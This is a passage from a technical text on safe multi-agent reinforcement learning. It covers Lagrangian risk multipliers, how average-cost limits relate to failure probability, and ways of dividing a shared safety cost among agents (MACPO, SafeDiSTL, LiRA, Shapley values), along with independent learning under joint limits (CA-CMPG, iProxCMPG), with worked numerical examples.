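This is the proportional rule for adjusting a price of risk, with average cost in place of total demand. In a market, each agent works out its best response before the price changes again. Learning agents change their policies only a little between updates, so the multiplier λ is adjusted based on the behaviour of partly trained agents. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that agents may break the limit during training if λ is too small, and may learn too slowly if it starts too large.

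Because the limit applies to an average, the best policy may be randomized. In the earlier example of two robots with dangerous shortcuts, the best fixed plan under the 0.2 percent limit sent only B and saved 3 units. A's shortcut saves 6 units at a risk of 0.3 percent. Sending only A, on a random two-thirds of missions, saves 4 units on average with an average risk of 0.2 percent. But on the missions when A takes the shortcut, the risk is above the limit.

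### Expected cost and the chance of failure

A limit on average cost implies a limit on the chance of failure only if the cost has the right form. Suppose the cost is 1 for each failure, with no discounting, and N is the number of failures in an episode. The reasoning behind the union bound then gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ d.

A budget of 0.1 then keeps the chance of any failure at or below 10 percent. This bound is loose if failures come in clusters, as is the bound from Wachi and colleagues for time spent in unsafe states.

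The bound becomes exact if the program assigns a cost only to the first failure. Schmid and colleagues describe how to do this by adding a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether anything unsafe has happened yet. The average cost then equals the probability of failure.

When costs are discounted, the budget no longer equals the maximum probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 has a discounted cost of only 0.37, so a team whose failures all happen at that step could fail in 27 percent of episodes and still meet a budget of 0.1. Many training programs discount by default, so a planner who wants to limit the probability of failure has to check this setting.

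Limiting the average of a cost that measures severity, such as the depth of a collision in centimetres, doesn't limit the probability of a violation either. An average of 0.6 cm could mean a 6 cm collision in one episode out of ten or a 0.6 cm collision in every episode. If every collision has a cost of at least m, the probability of a collision is at most d/m, but slight scrapes make m close to zero and the bound too loose to be useful.

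### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two algorithms that most later work on safe learning in teams uses as baselines. In the paper's version of the game, the agents share a reward, but each has its own costs and limits. An agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, but other agents can still affect it by changing the next state. For example, when a car runs a red light, the resulting traffic can endanger other drivers moments later.

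These limits work like exposure budgets. They also bound the team's chance of any failure if each agent's cost is the undiscounted count of its own failures.

In MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation), the agents update their policies one after another, in a random order that changes each round. Each agent looks for a policy that increases the team's reward, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated. The new policy must stay close to the agent's old one and keep the agent's estimated cost within its limit, with some room for the effect of the other agents' changes. Gu and colleagues prove that if the agents start from safe policies and do these calculations exactly, the team's reward never falls from one round to the next and every agent stays within its limits throughout training.

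Real training programs have to estimate costs from samples, and they check that the new policy is close to the old one only on average, not in every state. An update can therefore break a limit, in which case MACPO takes a step that only reduces cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian, a simpler method, keeps the sequence of updates but replaces the strict limits with a multiplier for each agent's cost.

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots that must not touch dangerous areas, with different agents controlling different body parts. Safety costs fell to about zero, even when training started from unsafe policies. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than the best algorithm that ignored safety.

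Later methods mostly extend this work in one direction at a time. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a 2024 algorithm, Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian, in which each agent considers only neighbours within a few links in a communication network, so training remains practical for large teams. *Co2PO* (2026) adds hazard prediction and lets agents communicate selectively. In its tests, MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limits but became too cautious to earn much reward, and MACPO did consistently worse than Co2PO.

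*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) addresses how much experience training needs. In a small battle scenario from the game StarCraft with a cost limit of zero, its method won 95 percent of games after 100,000 interactions. MACPO had won none by then, but won 99 percent after 5 million. In a larger scenario, the new method won 82 percent and MACPO won none, although some of the MACPO runs stopped early. The new method did not learn to stay safe in that scenario, where its average cost was 4.2 and the limit was again zero.

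### Three robots and one payload

Giving each agent a separate safety cost works when it is clear which agent caused a failure. Zheng and colleagues consider three robots pushing a large payload across a warehouse. When the payload hits an obstacle, the cost does not belong to any one robot. To get past the obstacle, one robot needed to push sideways while the other two kept pushing towards the goal.

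The simplest training signal subtracts the full safety cost from every robot's reward. Suppose the progress from this push was worth 2 units to the team and the collision cost, multiplied by λ, was 3. Each robot receives 2 − 3 = −1, so all three become less likely to repeat what they did, even though two of them were right to push forward. If this happens often enough, the robots learn to stop pushing near obstacles.

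In principle, robots that all receive the same safety cost can still learn the right behavior over a long period. The robots vary their actions at random, and the one whose sideways pushes prevent collisions will gradually learn that those pushes go with lower costs. But each robot's cost also reflects what the others happened to do, and this noise grows with the size of the team. Attributing the cost more accurately to individual robots can let them learn from fewer collisions.

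Giving each agent its own multiplier doesn't help if every multiplier responds to the same total. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Who Bears the Burden?* with three buildings that share a limit on electricity use. The multipliers started equal, received identical costs, and stayed equal, so the results were exactly the same as with one multiplier.

### How SafeDiSTL divides the blame

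SafeDiSTL, Zheng and colleagues' method, starts from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, such as "the payload always stays clear of the obstacles". The method scores each episode by the smallest safety margin during it. A negative score means the requirement was violated, and the size of that score is the episode's cost.

At each step, the program adds to this cost only the amount by which the violation exceeds its previous maximum. If the payload overlaps the forbidden zone by 0, 2, 5, 3 and 6 cm in successive steps, the added costs are 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1. Their total is 6, the worst overlap in the episode, while adding up the overlap at every step would give 16. This running-maximum cost suits damage that depends on the worst moment. It would be a poor measure of a radiation dose, because continued exposure at the same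 level adds no cost.

The program then divides each charge among the robots. For robot i at time t, it calculates the sensitivity zᵢₜ, which is how strongly a small change in that robot's action would have changed the safety score of the whole episode. It gets this by working backwards through the equations of the simulator, so it includes effects that appear many steps later. (It uses a smoothed version of the score here, because the exact minimum depends only on the single worst moment.) The weights and charges are

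wᵢₜ = zᵢₜ / (z₁ₜ + … + z_Nₜ)

charge to robot i = N × Δcₜ × wᵢₜ,

where Δcₜ is the increase in the running maximum and N is the number of robots. If no robot's action had any influence, the weights are equal.

At each step the weights add up to 1, so the charges average Δcₜ across the team, and these averages sum to the original cost over the episode. With an increase of 3 and weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the three robots are charged 7.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 3. If the push is again worth 2 units and λ is 1, their signals are −5.2, 1.1 and 1.1. The average is still −1, as with equal blame, but two of the robots now learn to keep pushing.

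The multiplier still depends on the team's full cost, so dividing that cost among the robots doesn't loosen the team's limit. The divided charges stay at the steps where the violation got worse. To teach the robots about earlier mistakes, the program trains networks to predict each robot's future charges, and each robot learns to avoid actions that raise its predicted charges.

### Results on three tasks

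Zheng and colleagues trained each method six times on each task. In the transport task, three robots push a package around one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, four vehicles pass through two gaps while staying close enough to communicate. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the team reached the goal without breaking the shared constraint. MAPPO is the same kind of training without a safety cost. The last column shows the best of four versions that applied the safety cost equally to every robot.

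| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL | Equal blame, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | 8.8% | 0% | 7.0% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| Transport, two obstacles | 2.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Transport, three obstacles | 1.0% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Navigation | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 43.9% | 12.0% |

SafeDiSTL did best in every row of the table, but its absolute results are modest. With three obstacles, its small lead is within the variation between training runs, and it kept the payload clear in only 17.4 percent of episodes, compared with 21.2 percent for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

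The comparison with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also tests several changes at once. Those two methods used a cost for each step instead of the running maximum, and in transport and navigation they trained a separate policy for each robot, while SafeDiSTL trained one policy for all. The equal-blame versions are a closer comparison because they also use a single policy, and two of them use the same running-maximum cost.

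In transport, these versions failed as expected from the payload example. With one obstacle, the equal-blame version with the same cost and simple multiplier updates stayed clear in 74 percent of episodes but reached the goal in only 0.5 percent. SafeDiSTL stayed clear in 82 percent and reached the goal in 42 percent. In navigation, the same equal-blame version reached the goal in 54 percent of episodes but kept the vehicles connected in fewer than 3 percent, so the penalty was too weak there, rather than too strong as in transport.

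The traffic task does not support the case for dividing blame. Six outer districts send vehicles through a shared centre, which jams if too many enter. SafeDiSTL completed 71 percent as many trips as MAPPO while nearly eliminating overloads, compared with 48 percent for MACPO and 42 percent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. But with equal blame and the running-maximum cost, the figure was 79 percent, and overloads were almost as rare. With equal blame and a cost for each step, it was only 39 percent. SafeDiSTL's improvement over the older methods in this task therefore seems to come from the way it measures cost. Dividing blame may not help here because the districts play similar roles, so equal shares are already about right.

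Results also depended heavily on how the program updated the multiplier. When the traffic version with equal blame and the running-maximum cost used Adam, a popular method that adapts its own step sizes, it behaved as if it had no safety limit, completing as many trips as MAPPO and overloading the centre just as much.

### What the sensitivities miss

SafeDiSTL needs a simulator whose equations it can differentiate. This is difficult when objects collide or slide against each other, which is common in robotics. Zheng and colleagues suggest changing each action slightly and running the simulation again, but that takes many more runs. Training is also centralized, because a single program needs the positions and actions of all the robots for the whole episode. After training, each robot acts on its own observations.

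The sensitivity measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction. If one robot is pushing the payload into an obstacle and another is pushing just as effectively to keep it away, both receive the same share of the blame. The second robot may then learn to stop helping. Zheng and colleagues name direction as a subject for future work.

They also note that preserving the total cost doesn't make the learning signal correct. Assigning every agent an equal cost gives a noisy signal but, with exact calculations, one that points on average towards lower team cost. Divided costs give a less noisy signal that can point in a different direction. The experiments suggest that this trade-off is often worthwhile, but don't show that it always is.

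The limit applies to the average size of the worst violation, so it does not directly bound the chance that the payload hits something.

### Other ways to assign blame

A counterfactual method compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest assigning each agent the amount it adds to the team's risk, and describe a general solution as an open problem. The idea is well established for rewards. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to reward agents for covering landmarks, by comparing the team's coverage with and without each agent. COMA, a 2018 method that Zheng and colleagues discuss, compares the result of an agent's action with the average result of its alternatives while holding the others' actions fixed.

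The counterfactual costs assigned to each agent may not add up to the shared cost. Suppose two robots push a payload into a wall, causing damage with a cost of 1, and either push alone would have caused the same damage. Removing either robot changes nothing, so each is assigned 0 and neither has a reason to improve. If the damage instead requires both pushes, removing either robot prevents it, so each is assigned 1 and the total is 2.

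The Shapley value gives each robot one half in both cases, and the shares always add up to the total cost. But the program would have to recalculate or resample the costs of subgroups for every decision. Someone must also decide what an absent robot would have done, since a payload with two robots missing may not move at all. STAS, another method that Zheng and colleagues discuss, spreads the team's reward over time and then divides it among agents using Shapley values.

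SafeDiSTL's sensitivities avoid both problems, because they add up and one backward pass through the simulation computes all of them. But they measure only the effects of small changes. If a robot is pushing so hard that a slightly weaker push would make no difference, its sensitivity is near zero even if stopping altogether would have prevented the collision. Zheng and colleagues did not test SafeDiSTL against a counterfactual or Shapley method, so it is unclear which divides safety costs best in practice.

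Cao and colleagues choose the shares that most increase the team's total reward, regardless of who caused the violation. In their example, two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. Either can give way, and the one without an urgent package should. Their method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier for the team and learns what share of the penalty each agent should bear. It runs several short training trials from the current point to estimate how the shares affect the team's reward, then adjusts the shares and discards the trials.

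In the test with three buildings, LiRA gave 39.5 and 38.7 percent of the penalty to the two that tended to cool too much, and 21.8 percent to the one that ran warm. The overcooled buildings could both save electricity and become more comfortable. Averaged over three training runs, the discomfort score fell by 14 percent, with electricity use still just within the limit. With four simulated cars, LiRA had 0.89 safety events per thousand steps against a limit of 1, compared with 1.02 for equal shares and 1.34 for separate multipliers.

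These gains depend on tuning. When Cao and colleagues halved the speed at which the shares change in the buildings test, the discomfort score was worse than with equal shares and electricity use went over the limit. The shares also stay fixed during an episode, so unlike SafeDiSTL, the method can't shift responsibility to whichever robot is nearest the obstacle.

### Blame in training is not a cap

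How a program divides blame affects which agents take risks later. An agent that receives most of the penalty learns to be more careful, and the team may then rely on others for the dangerous parts of the job. But a share of the penalty, such as a Shapley charge, does not limit exposure, so one robot could still account for all the risk the team is allowed. The robot with the most influence over a collision may also not be the one damaged.

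Protecting each robot requires giving it a separate cost and budget, as in MACPO. In SafeDiSTL, Zheng and colleagues let each robot have its own constraints, such as keeping its distance from obstacles, with their own multipliers. The program leaves these individual costs out when it divides the shared one, so a robot assigned little of the shared cost for the payload is still penalized in full for its own near misses.

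Even these budgets work through penalties, which may be too weak. In one group of simulations, Zheng and colleagues capped the multiplier for a robot's own constraints at 2. A robot that gains more than 2 units of reward for each unit of violation would then do better by breaking its limit, however long training continues.

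## Whether a joint limit holds when agents learn independently

Most of the training methods described so far rely on a central program. Robots that have different owners or are out of radio contact may have to learn without one. In independent learning, each agent sees only the state, its own actions, and its own reward and cost signals. It can't see how other agents are changing, even though those changes affect whether its behaviour is safe.

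### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Two agents each choose a safe or a risky action, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Second agent safe | Second agent risky |
|---|---|---|
| First agent safe | 3 | 2 |
| First agent risky | 2 | 4 |

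The cost is 1 if both agents choose the risky action and 0 otherwise. The average cost must be at most one half, so both agents may be risky together at most 50 percent of the time. If the first agent is risky with probability p and the second, independently, with probability q, the average reward is

3 − p − q + 3pq

and the limit is pq ≤ 0.5.

Suppose both agents are risky 60 percent of the time, which makes the joint risk 36 percent and the average reward 2.88. The first agent finds that if the second stayed at 60 percent, it could be risky 83.3 percent of the time and still meet the joint limit, because 0.833 × 0.6 = 0.5. The reward would rise to 3.07. The second agent makes the same calculation, and both change at once. The joint risk is now 0.833 × 0.833, or 69 percent. Each agent then finds that it must drop back to 60 percent, and both do. If they keep doing this, the joint risk alternates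 between 36 and 69 percent indefinitely.

Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but don't always prevent it. If both agents are at 70 percent and each adds one percentage point, the joint risk rises to 50.4 percent, although either change alone would raise it only to 49.7 percent.

### Why a penalty fails and a shared coin works

For any given joint risk pq, the reward is highest when p and q are equal. Under the best independent policies, each agent is therefore risky with probability √0.5, or 70.7 percent, and the reward is about 3.09.

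The usual training method replaces the limit with a penalty, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and looks for the policies that maximise

3 − p − q + 3pq − λ(pq − 0.5).

For any penalty λ, the highest score comes from both agents always being safe, which scores 3 + λ/2, or both always being risky, which scores 4 − λ/2. This highest score is smallest at λ = 1, where both options score 3.5. For a single learning agent, that minimum would equal the best reward possible within the limit, a property called strong duality. Here the best reward within the limit is only 3.09. The policies that achieve it use the limit exactly, so they score 3.09 at every λ and the penalty method never selects them. It selects either the safe pair, which earns 3, or the risky pair, which breaks the limit every time.

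The agents can close the gap by sharing a coin toss. If both are risky on heads and safe on tails, the average reward is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 and the joint risk is exactly 50 percent. Coordination thus adds about 0.41 to the average reward in this game. Alatur and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a single controller can choose any probability distribution over the four pairs of actions, but independent agents can produce only those in which the two choices are unrelated. The agents don't need a radio link to coordinate, since an operator could load the same list of coin tosses into both before the mission.

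The penalty can fail even when there is no gap. Alatur and colleagues change both rewards of 2 to 3, so the average reward becomes 3 + pq and the best value within the limit is 3.5. At λ = 1 the penalty exactly cancels the gain from joint risk, so every pair of policies scores 3.5. An agent following the penalised reward therefore has no reason to prefer a pair that stays within the limit over one that exceeds it.

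Learners can also get stuck. In an example with the original rewards, both agents start out always risky, λ starts at 0, and each round of training raises λ by a tenth of the excess cost. The excess is 0.5, so λ rises by 0.05 a round. An agent that switches to safe alone earns 2 instead of 4 − λ, so neither switches until λ passes 2, which takes 40 rounds. Then both switch, and neither has a reason to go back alone. The team breaks the limit throughout those 40 rounds and ends with a reward of 3.

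A later theorem doesn't overturn the counterexample for agents that randomise separately. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) states that strong duality holds if every agent can always bring the cost below the limit by some margin, whatever the others do. The two-agent game meets this condition, because either agent can bring the cost to zero by being safe, but it still has a gap. The proof assumes that the team can mix any two joint behaviours in any proportion. Independent agents can't reproduce the shared coin, which is an equal mixture of "both safe" and "both risky".

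### Splitting the limit before learning starts

Another remedy is to divide the limit in advance, as planners do with a team failure limit. If neither agent may ever be risky more than 70.7 percent of the time, pq can't exceed 0.5. The limit then holds in every round, whatever each agent's learning speed or method, provided the agents randomise independently.

In this game the caps allow the best independent policies, in which each agent is risky exactly 70.7 percent of the time, but they don't guarantee that the agents will find those policies. An agent gains by being risky more often only if the other is risky more than a third of the time. Two learners that both start above one third will climb to the caps and earn 3.09, while two that start below it will settle on always being safe and earn 3. If the agents had different rewards, equal caps might also exclude the best pair of policies,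 a problem that a market price for risk is meant to solve.

The assumption of independent randomness can fail when agents share a seed, the starting number from which software usually generates random numbers. Two copies of the same program with the same seed would be risky on the same occasions, so the joint risk would be 70.7 percent. Each agent's own record would look normal, because each would still be risky 70.7 percent of the time.

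A cap of 50 percent for each agent is safe however their choices are related, because the two agents can't be risky at the same time more often than either one is risky. The table shows the results when both agents use their whole cap.

| Cap for each agent | Independent choices: joint risk and reward | Same seed: joint risk and reward |
|---|---|---|
| 70.7% | 50%, 3.09 | 70.7% (over), 3.71 |
| 50% | 25%, 2.75 | 50%, 3.50 |

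Under the lower cap, independent learners at 50 percent each earn less than the 3 they would get by always being safe, but neither can improve by cutting its own risk alone. With a common seed, they get the full value of the shared coin under the same cap.

Caps become stricter when a mission has many steps. If a mission has ten steps and both agents may be risky on at most 0.5 of them on average, the joint risk at each step can be 5 percent. Each agent's cap is then √0.05, or 22.4 percent, if their choices are independent, and 5 percent if nothing is known about how the choices are related. These caps hold whatever happens during the mission, but they leave much of the limit unused if only a few steps offer a risky action. Someone must also know beforehand which actions are dangerous and how they combine. If one agent's risky action could cause a failure by itself, the caps must come from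 the union bound instead.

### Learning by taking turns

Agents can also avoid simultaneous changes by taking turns. Alatur and colleagues prove that this works in *constrained Markov potential games*, which they introduce. In a potential game, whenever any one agent changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. If the whole team shares one reward, the potential is that reward. Agents with different goals can also have a potential, as in some models of drivers choosing routes through traffic. The constrained version adds limits on average costs, which depend on what all the agents do.

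The aim is a constrained Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that keeps the joint limit and from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while still keeping the limit. The policies that maximise the potential within the limit always form one, but finding them becomes impractical as the team grows. Alatur and colleagues' algorithm, CA-CMPG, settles for any approximate equilibrium:

1. The agents start from policies that keep the limit.
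2. Each agent works out its best policy within the limit, assuming that the others keep their current policies.
3. The agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy, and the others stay as they are.
4. The agents repeat this until none of them can gain more than a small amount, ε.

While the others stay fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, for which penalty methods do work. The process also ends after at most 2nH/ε rounds, where n is the number of agents, H is the number of steps in an episode and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. This is because each accepted change raises the potential by more than ε/2, and the potential can rise by at most nH in total. For two agents, six steps and an ε of 0.1, the maximum is 240 rounds.

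The equilibrium depends on the starting point. In the two-agent game, if both agents start at 60 percent, one moves to 83.3 percent and the reward is 3.07. If both start at 50 percent, the first to move becomes risky all the time, which holds the other at 50 percent and gives a reward of 3. If both start always safe, the algorithm stops immediately, also with a reward of 3. All three results stay within the limit, but none reaches 3.09. The first agent to move also takes all the slack, so the order of turns determines who gets the risk allowance, regardless of fairness.

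Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm with two agents crossing a 4-by-4 grid to the same target. Meeting before reaching the target counted as a collision, and the agents could average at most 0.1 collisions. They began with policies that avoided all collisions and ended with policies under which they collided once with probability 0.1. Under one solution of the penalty method, they collided every time. In another test, eight agents earned more reward by choosing the same action, but too much crowding in an unsafe state broke the limit. They learned to split evenly between the two most rewarding actions in that state.

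In these tests, the agents already knew how the environment responds to their actions. If they have to learn this, halving ε requires about 8 times as much data when they can query a simulator about any situation, and about 32 times as much when they must explore safely by acting in the environment.

These data guarantees also require that every agent can restore some slack on its own. In the two-agent game, either agent can do this by refusing to be risky. Under a team failure limit, however, no robot can undo the risk that another takes. If two robots have a 10 percent chance of at least one failure, a third can't bring the team below a 10 percent limit even by staying at home. The guarantees for unknown environments therefore don't cover the inspection team's failure limit in general.

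### Learning at the same time

Turn-taking needs a coordinator to compare the agents' gains and tell all but one to wait. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents iProxCMPG, an algorithm in which all the agents update at the same time, without that coordinator.

Each round starts from the current joint policy, πₜ, and aims for a slightly better one nearby. If Φ is the potential, C the average cost and d the limit, the goal is to

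maximise Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖²/2η

subject to C(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖²/2η + β ≤ d.

The term ‖π − πₜ‖² is the squared distance between the new policies and the old ones, η controls how strongly the method discourages large changes, and β is a small safety margin. This distance counts against the reward and uses up part of the limit, so a larger change must leave more room for error.

No agent knows the potential or the other agents' policies, so none can solve this problem alone. Instead, each agent takes many small steps. If the measured cost is within the limit, allowing for the margin and a tolerance that shrinks over the round, every agent moves its policy in the direction that raises its own reward. Otherwise, every agent moves its policy in the direction that lowers the cost. Both kinds of step also pull the policy back towards the one the agent had at the start of the round.

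This works without messages for two reasons. All the agents receive the same cost signal, so they switch between seeking reward and cutting cost at the same time. And in a potential game, the direction that raises an agent's own reward is its part of the direction that raises the potential. The agents' separate steps therefore add up to the step a central program would have taken.

At the end of a round, the agents randomly pick one of the later steps at which the cost was acceptable, and continue from the policies they had at that step. The proof requires them all to pick the same step. Suppose the two agents in the earlier game were risky 83.3 and 60 percent of the time at one step, and the reverse at another. The joint risk is within the limit at both steps, but it would be 69 percent if each agent went back to the step at which it was riskier. Agreeing on a random seed in advance would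 solve this, but the agents would no longer be entirely independent. They would also have to use separate random numbers to choose their actions, since the analysis assumes that they act independently.

The method needs a starting policy that is strictly within the limit, and it assumes that from any such policy the team can gain a fixed amount of slack without moving far. Under these assumptions, Jordan and colleagues prove that at least one round produces an approximate constrained equilibrium, though not necessarily the last round, so someone still has to identify the right one. With exact information about rewards and costs, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of steps by about 16. When the agents have to estimate these from experience, it multiplies the amount of data needed by about 128, compared with 32 for safe exploration by turn-taking.

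Their two simulations have only a handful of states each, and neither tests physical danger. The first has two, four or eight factories that choose between clean production, which earns 2, and dirty production, which earns 4. If any factory chooses dirty production, all of them pay a pollution tax of 4 in the next period. The joint limit represents a minimum total output by capping how often factories choose clean production. In the second simulation, small electricity producers share a limit on the energy they supply. In both, the agents settled on an equilibrium that approximately kept the limit on average.

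### Safety while the agents are still learning

A team can break its limit many times during training and still end with safe policies. These violations may not matter in a simulator, but they do if the robots learn in a real plant. The guarantee for iProxCMPG covers only the policies at the end of each round, and these keep the limit only on average over the random choice of step. The policies that agents try during a round may break the limit.

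Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, offer a stronger guarantee for simpler games. Each agent tries to increase

its own reward + η × log(remaining slack),

with one logarithm for each shared limit. The logarithm falls without bound as the slack approaches zero, so the agents feel an increasing push away from the limit before they reach it. They also take smaller steps as the slack shrinks, and no joint step can use more than half of what remains. All the agents see the same slack, so they can calculate the same step size without exchanging messages.

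This prevents the overshoot in the two-agent game. At 60 percent each, the agents have 14 percentage points of slack, and the next step must leave at least 7 of those points. With η = 0.01, they would settle at about 70.3 percent each, with a joint risk of 49.4 percent and a reward of 3.08. The agents give up a little reward to stay within the limit at every step.

Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the method on a two-player game with a limit on the product of the players' efforts, and on a five-player game of sending traffic through a network with two capacity limits. Both teams stayed within their limits throughout. Halving the permitted error takes about 8 times as many steps, so the stronger guarantee doesn't slow learning by this measure.

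The proof covers only static games, in which actions don't change a state that affects later choices. It also requires exact information about how rewards and costs respond to small changes. A robot that estimates its risk from a few dozen trials could misjudge how much risk the limit still allows and exceed it. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave noisy information and games with changing states to future work.

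All these methods also need a safe starting policy. Finding one can be NP-hard when there are several limits that depend on everyone's behaviour. It is often easier with a single limit, because the team can first learn to minimise the cost and ignore the reward. A robot team, for example, might start by staying out of the dangerous area.

Some methods keep a limit only over the long run. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025) repeat three steps. A solver finds an equilibrium for the current penalty, the agents follow it for a while, and the penalty then rises or falls according to the cost they incurred. They prove that the resulting sequence of policies keeps long-run average costs within their limits with probability 1, even in games without a potential function.

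In the two-agent game, this can make both agents switch between risky and safe behaviour together, because they respond to the same penalty. If the solver always returns the equilibrium with the highest penalised reward, both agents are risky while λ is below 1 and safe while it is above 1. The penalty stays near 1, the agents are risky about half the time, and they earn about 3.5 on average. But during each risky stage, the joint risk is 100 percent. Das and colleagues use the example of hunters who must spend a certain fraction of their time resting. A long-run average suits that requirement well, but it would suit a limit on losing robots much less, because a safe week doesn't bring back a robot destroyed the week before.

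A policy that stays within its limit on average cost in every round can still allow an accident on a particular mission. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish limits on average cost from limits that must hold at every moment, such as the maximum force on a robot's joint. Exceeding that force even once can cause permanent damage. Engineers often enforce the second kind of limit with a separate safety filter that blocks or corrects an action before the robot carries it out.

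### Separate limits, different algorithms and large problems

The proof for iProxCMPG requires all agents to share one cost, so it doesn't cover individual exposure budgets. If agents share the cost but have different thresholds, they can tell each other the thresholds and adopt the strictest. Jordan and colleagues say the method needs further work if the costs differ or the thresholds are private.

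A team may be able to get around this by treating each robot's exposure as a separate cost and broadcasting it to everyone, since Jordan and colleagues expect the method to handle several shared costs with minor changes. But the robots would then lose much of the privacy and the saving in communication that make independent learning attractive.

Separate limits also raise a more basic difficulty, because there may be no equilibrium for the agents to learn. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that one exists when the agents share a set of constraints, given some technical conditions. For separate constraints, the classical existence result by the economist Gérard Debreu assumes that every agent can always satisfy its own constraint, whatever the others do, but a reckless teammate can easily make that impossible.

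Other researchers relax some of these conditions, but usually by adding information or changing the type of game. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) gives each agent its own limit, but the agents choose their actions using information from their neighbours. Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, allow the potential to track the agents' incentives only approximately, but each agent learns by working out a best response to the others' policies, so this isn't independent learning either. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) studies a different class of games with linear joint limits, such as a cap on total electricity use. The limit in the two-agent game isn't linear, because it depends on the product of the agents'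 probabilities.

Jordan and colleagues also assume that every agent runs the same algorithm, which they acknowledge may be a form of implicit coordination. Robots from different manufacturers might not run the same one. In the two-agent game, a careful agent can compensate for a partner that is always risky by keeping its own risk at or below 50 percent. But under a 10 percent limit on team failure, a careful robot can't compensate for another robot that has a 12 percent chance of failing. An exposure cap that works outside the learning software, such as a lock on a dangerous area, doesn't depend on which algorithm each robot runs.

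The guarantees for CA-CMPG and iProxCMPG apply to problems small enough for each agent to store a separate rule for every state. Three robots on a 17-by-13 grid have about 10.8 million possible combinations of positions, before counting fires, damage or battery levels. The guarantees don't cover practical systems such as MACPO, which use neural networks to generalise across states.
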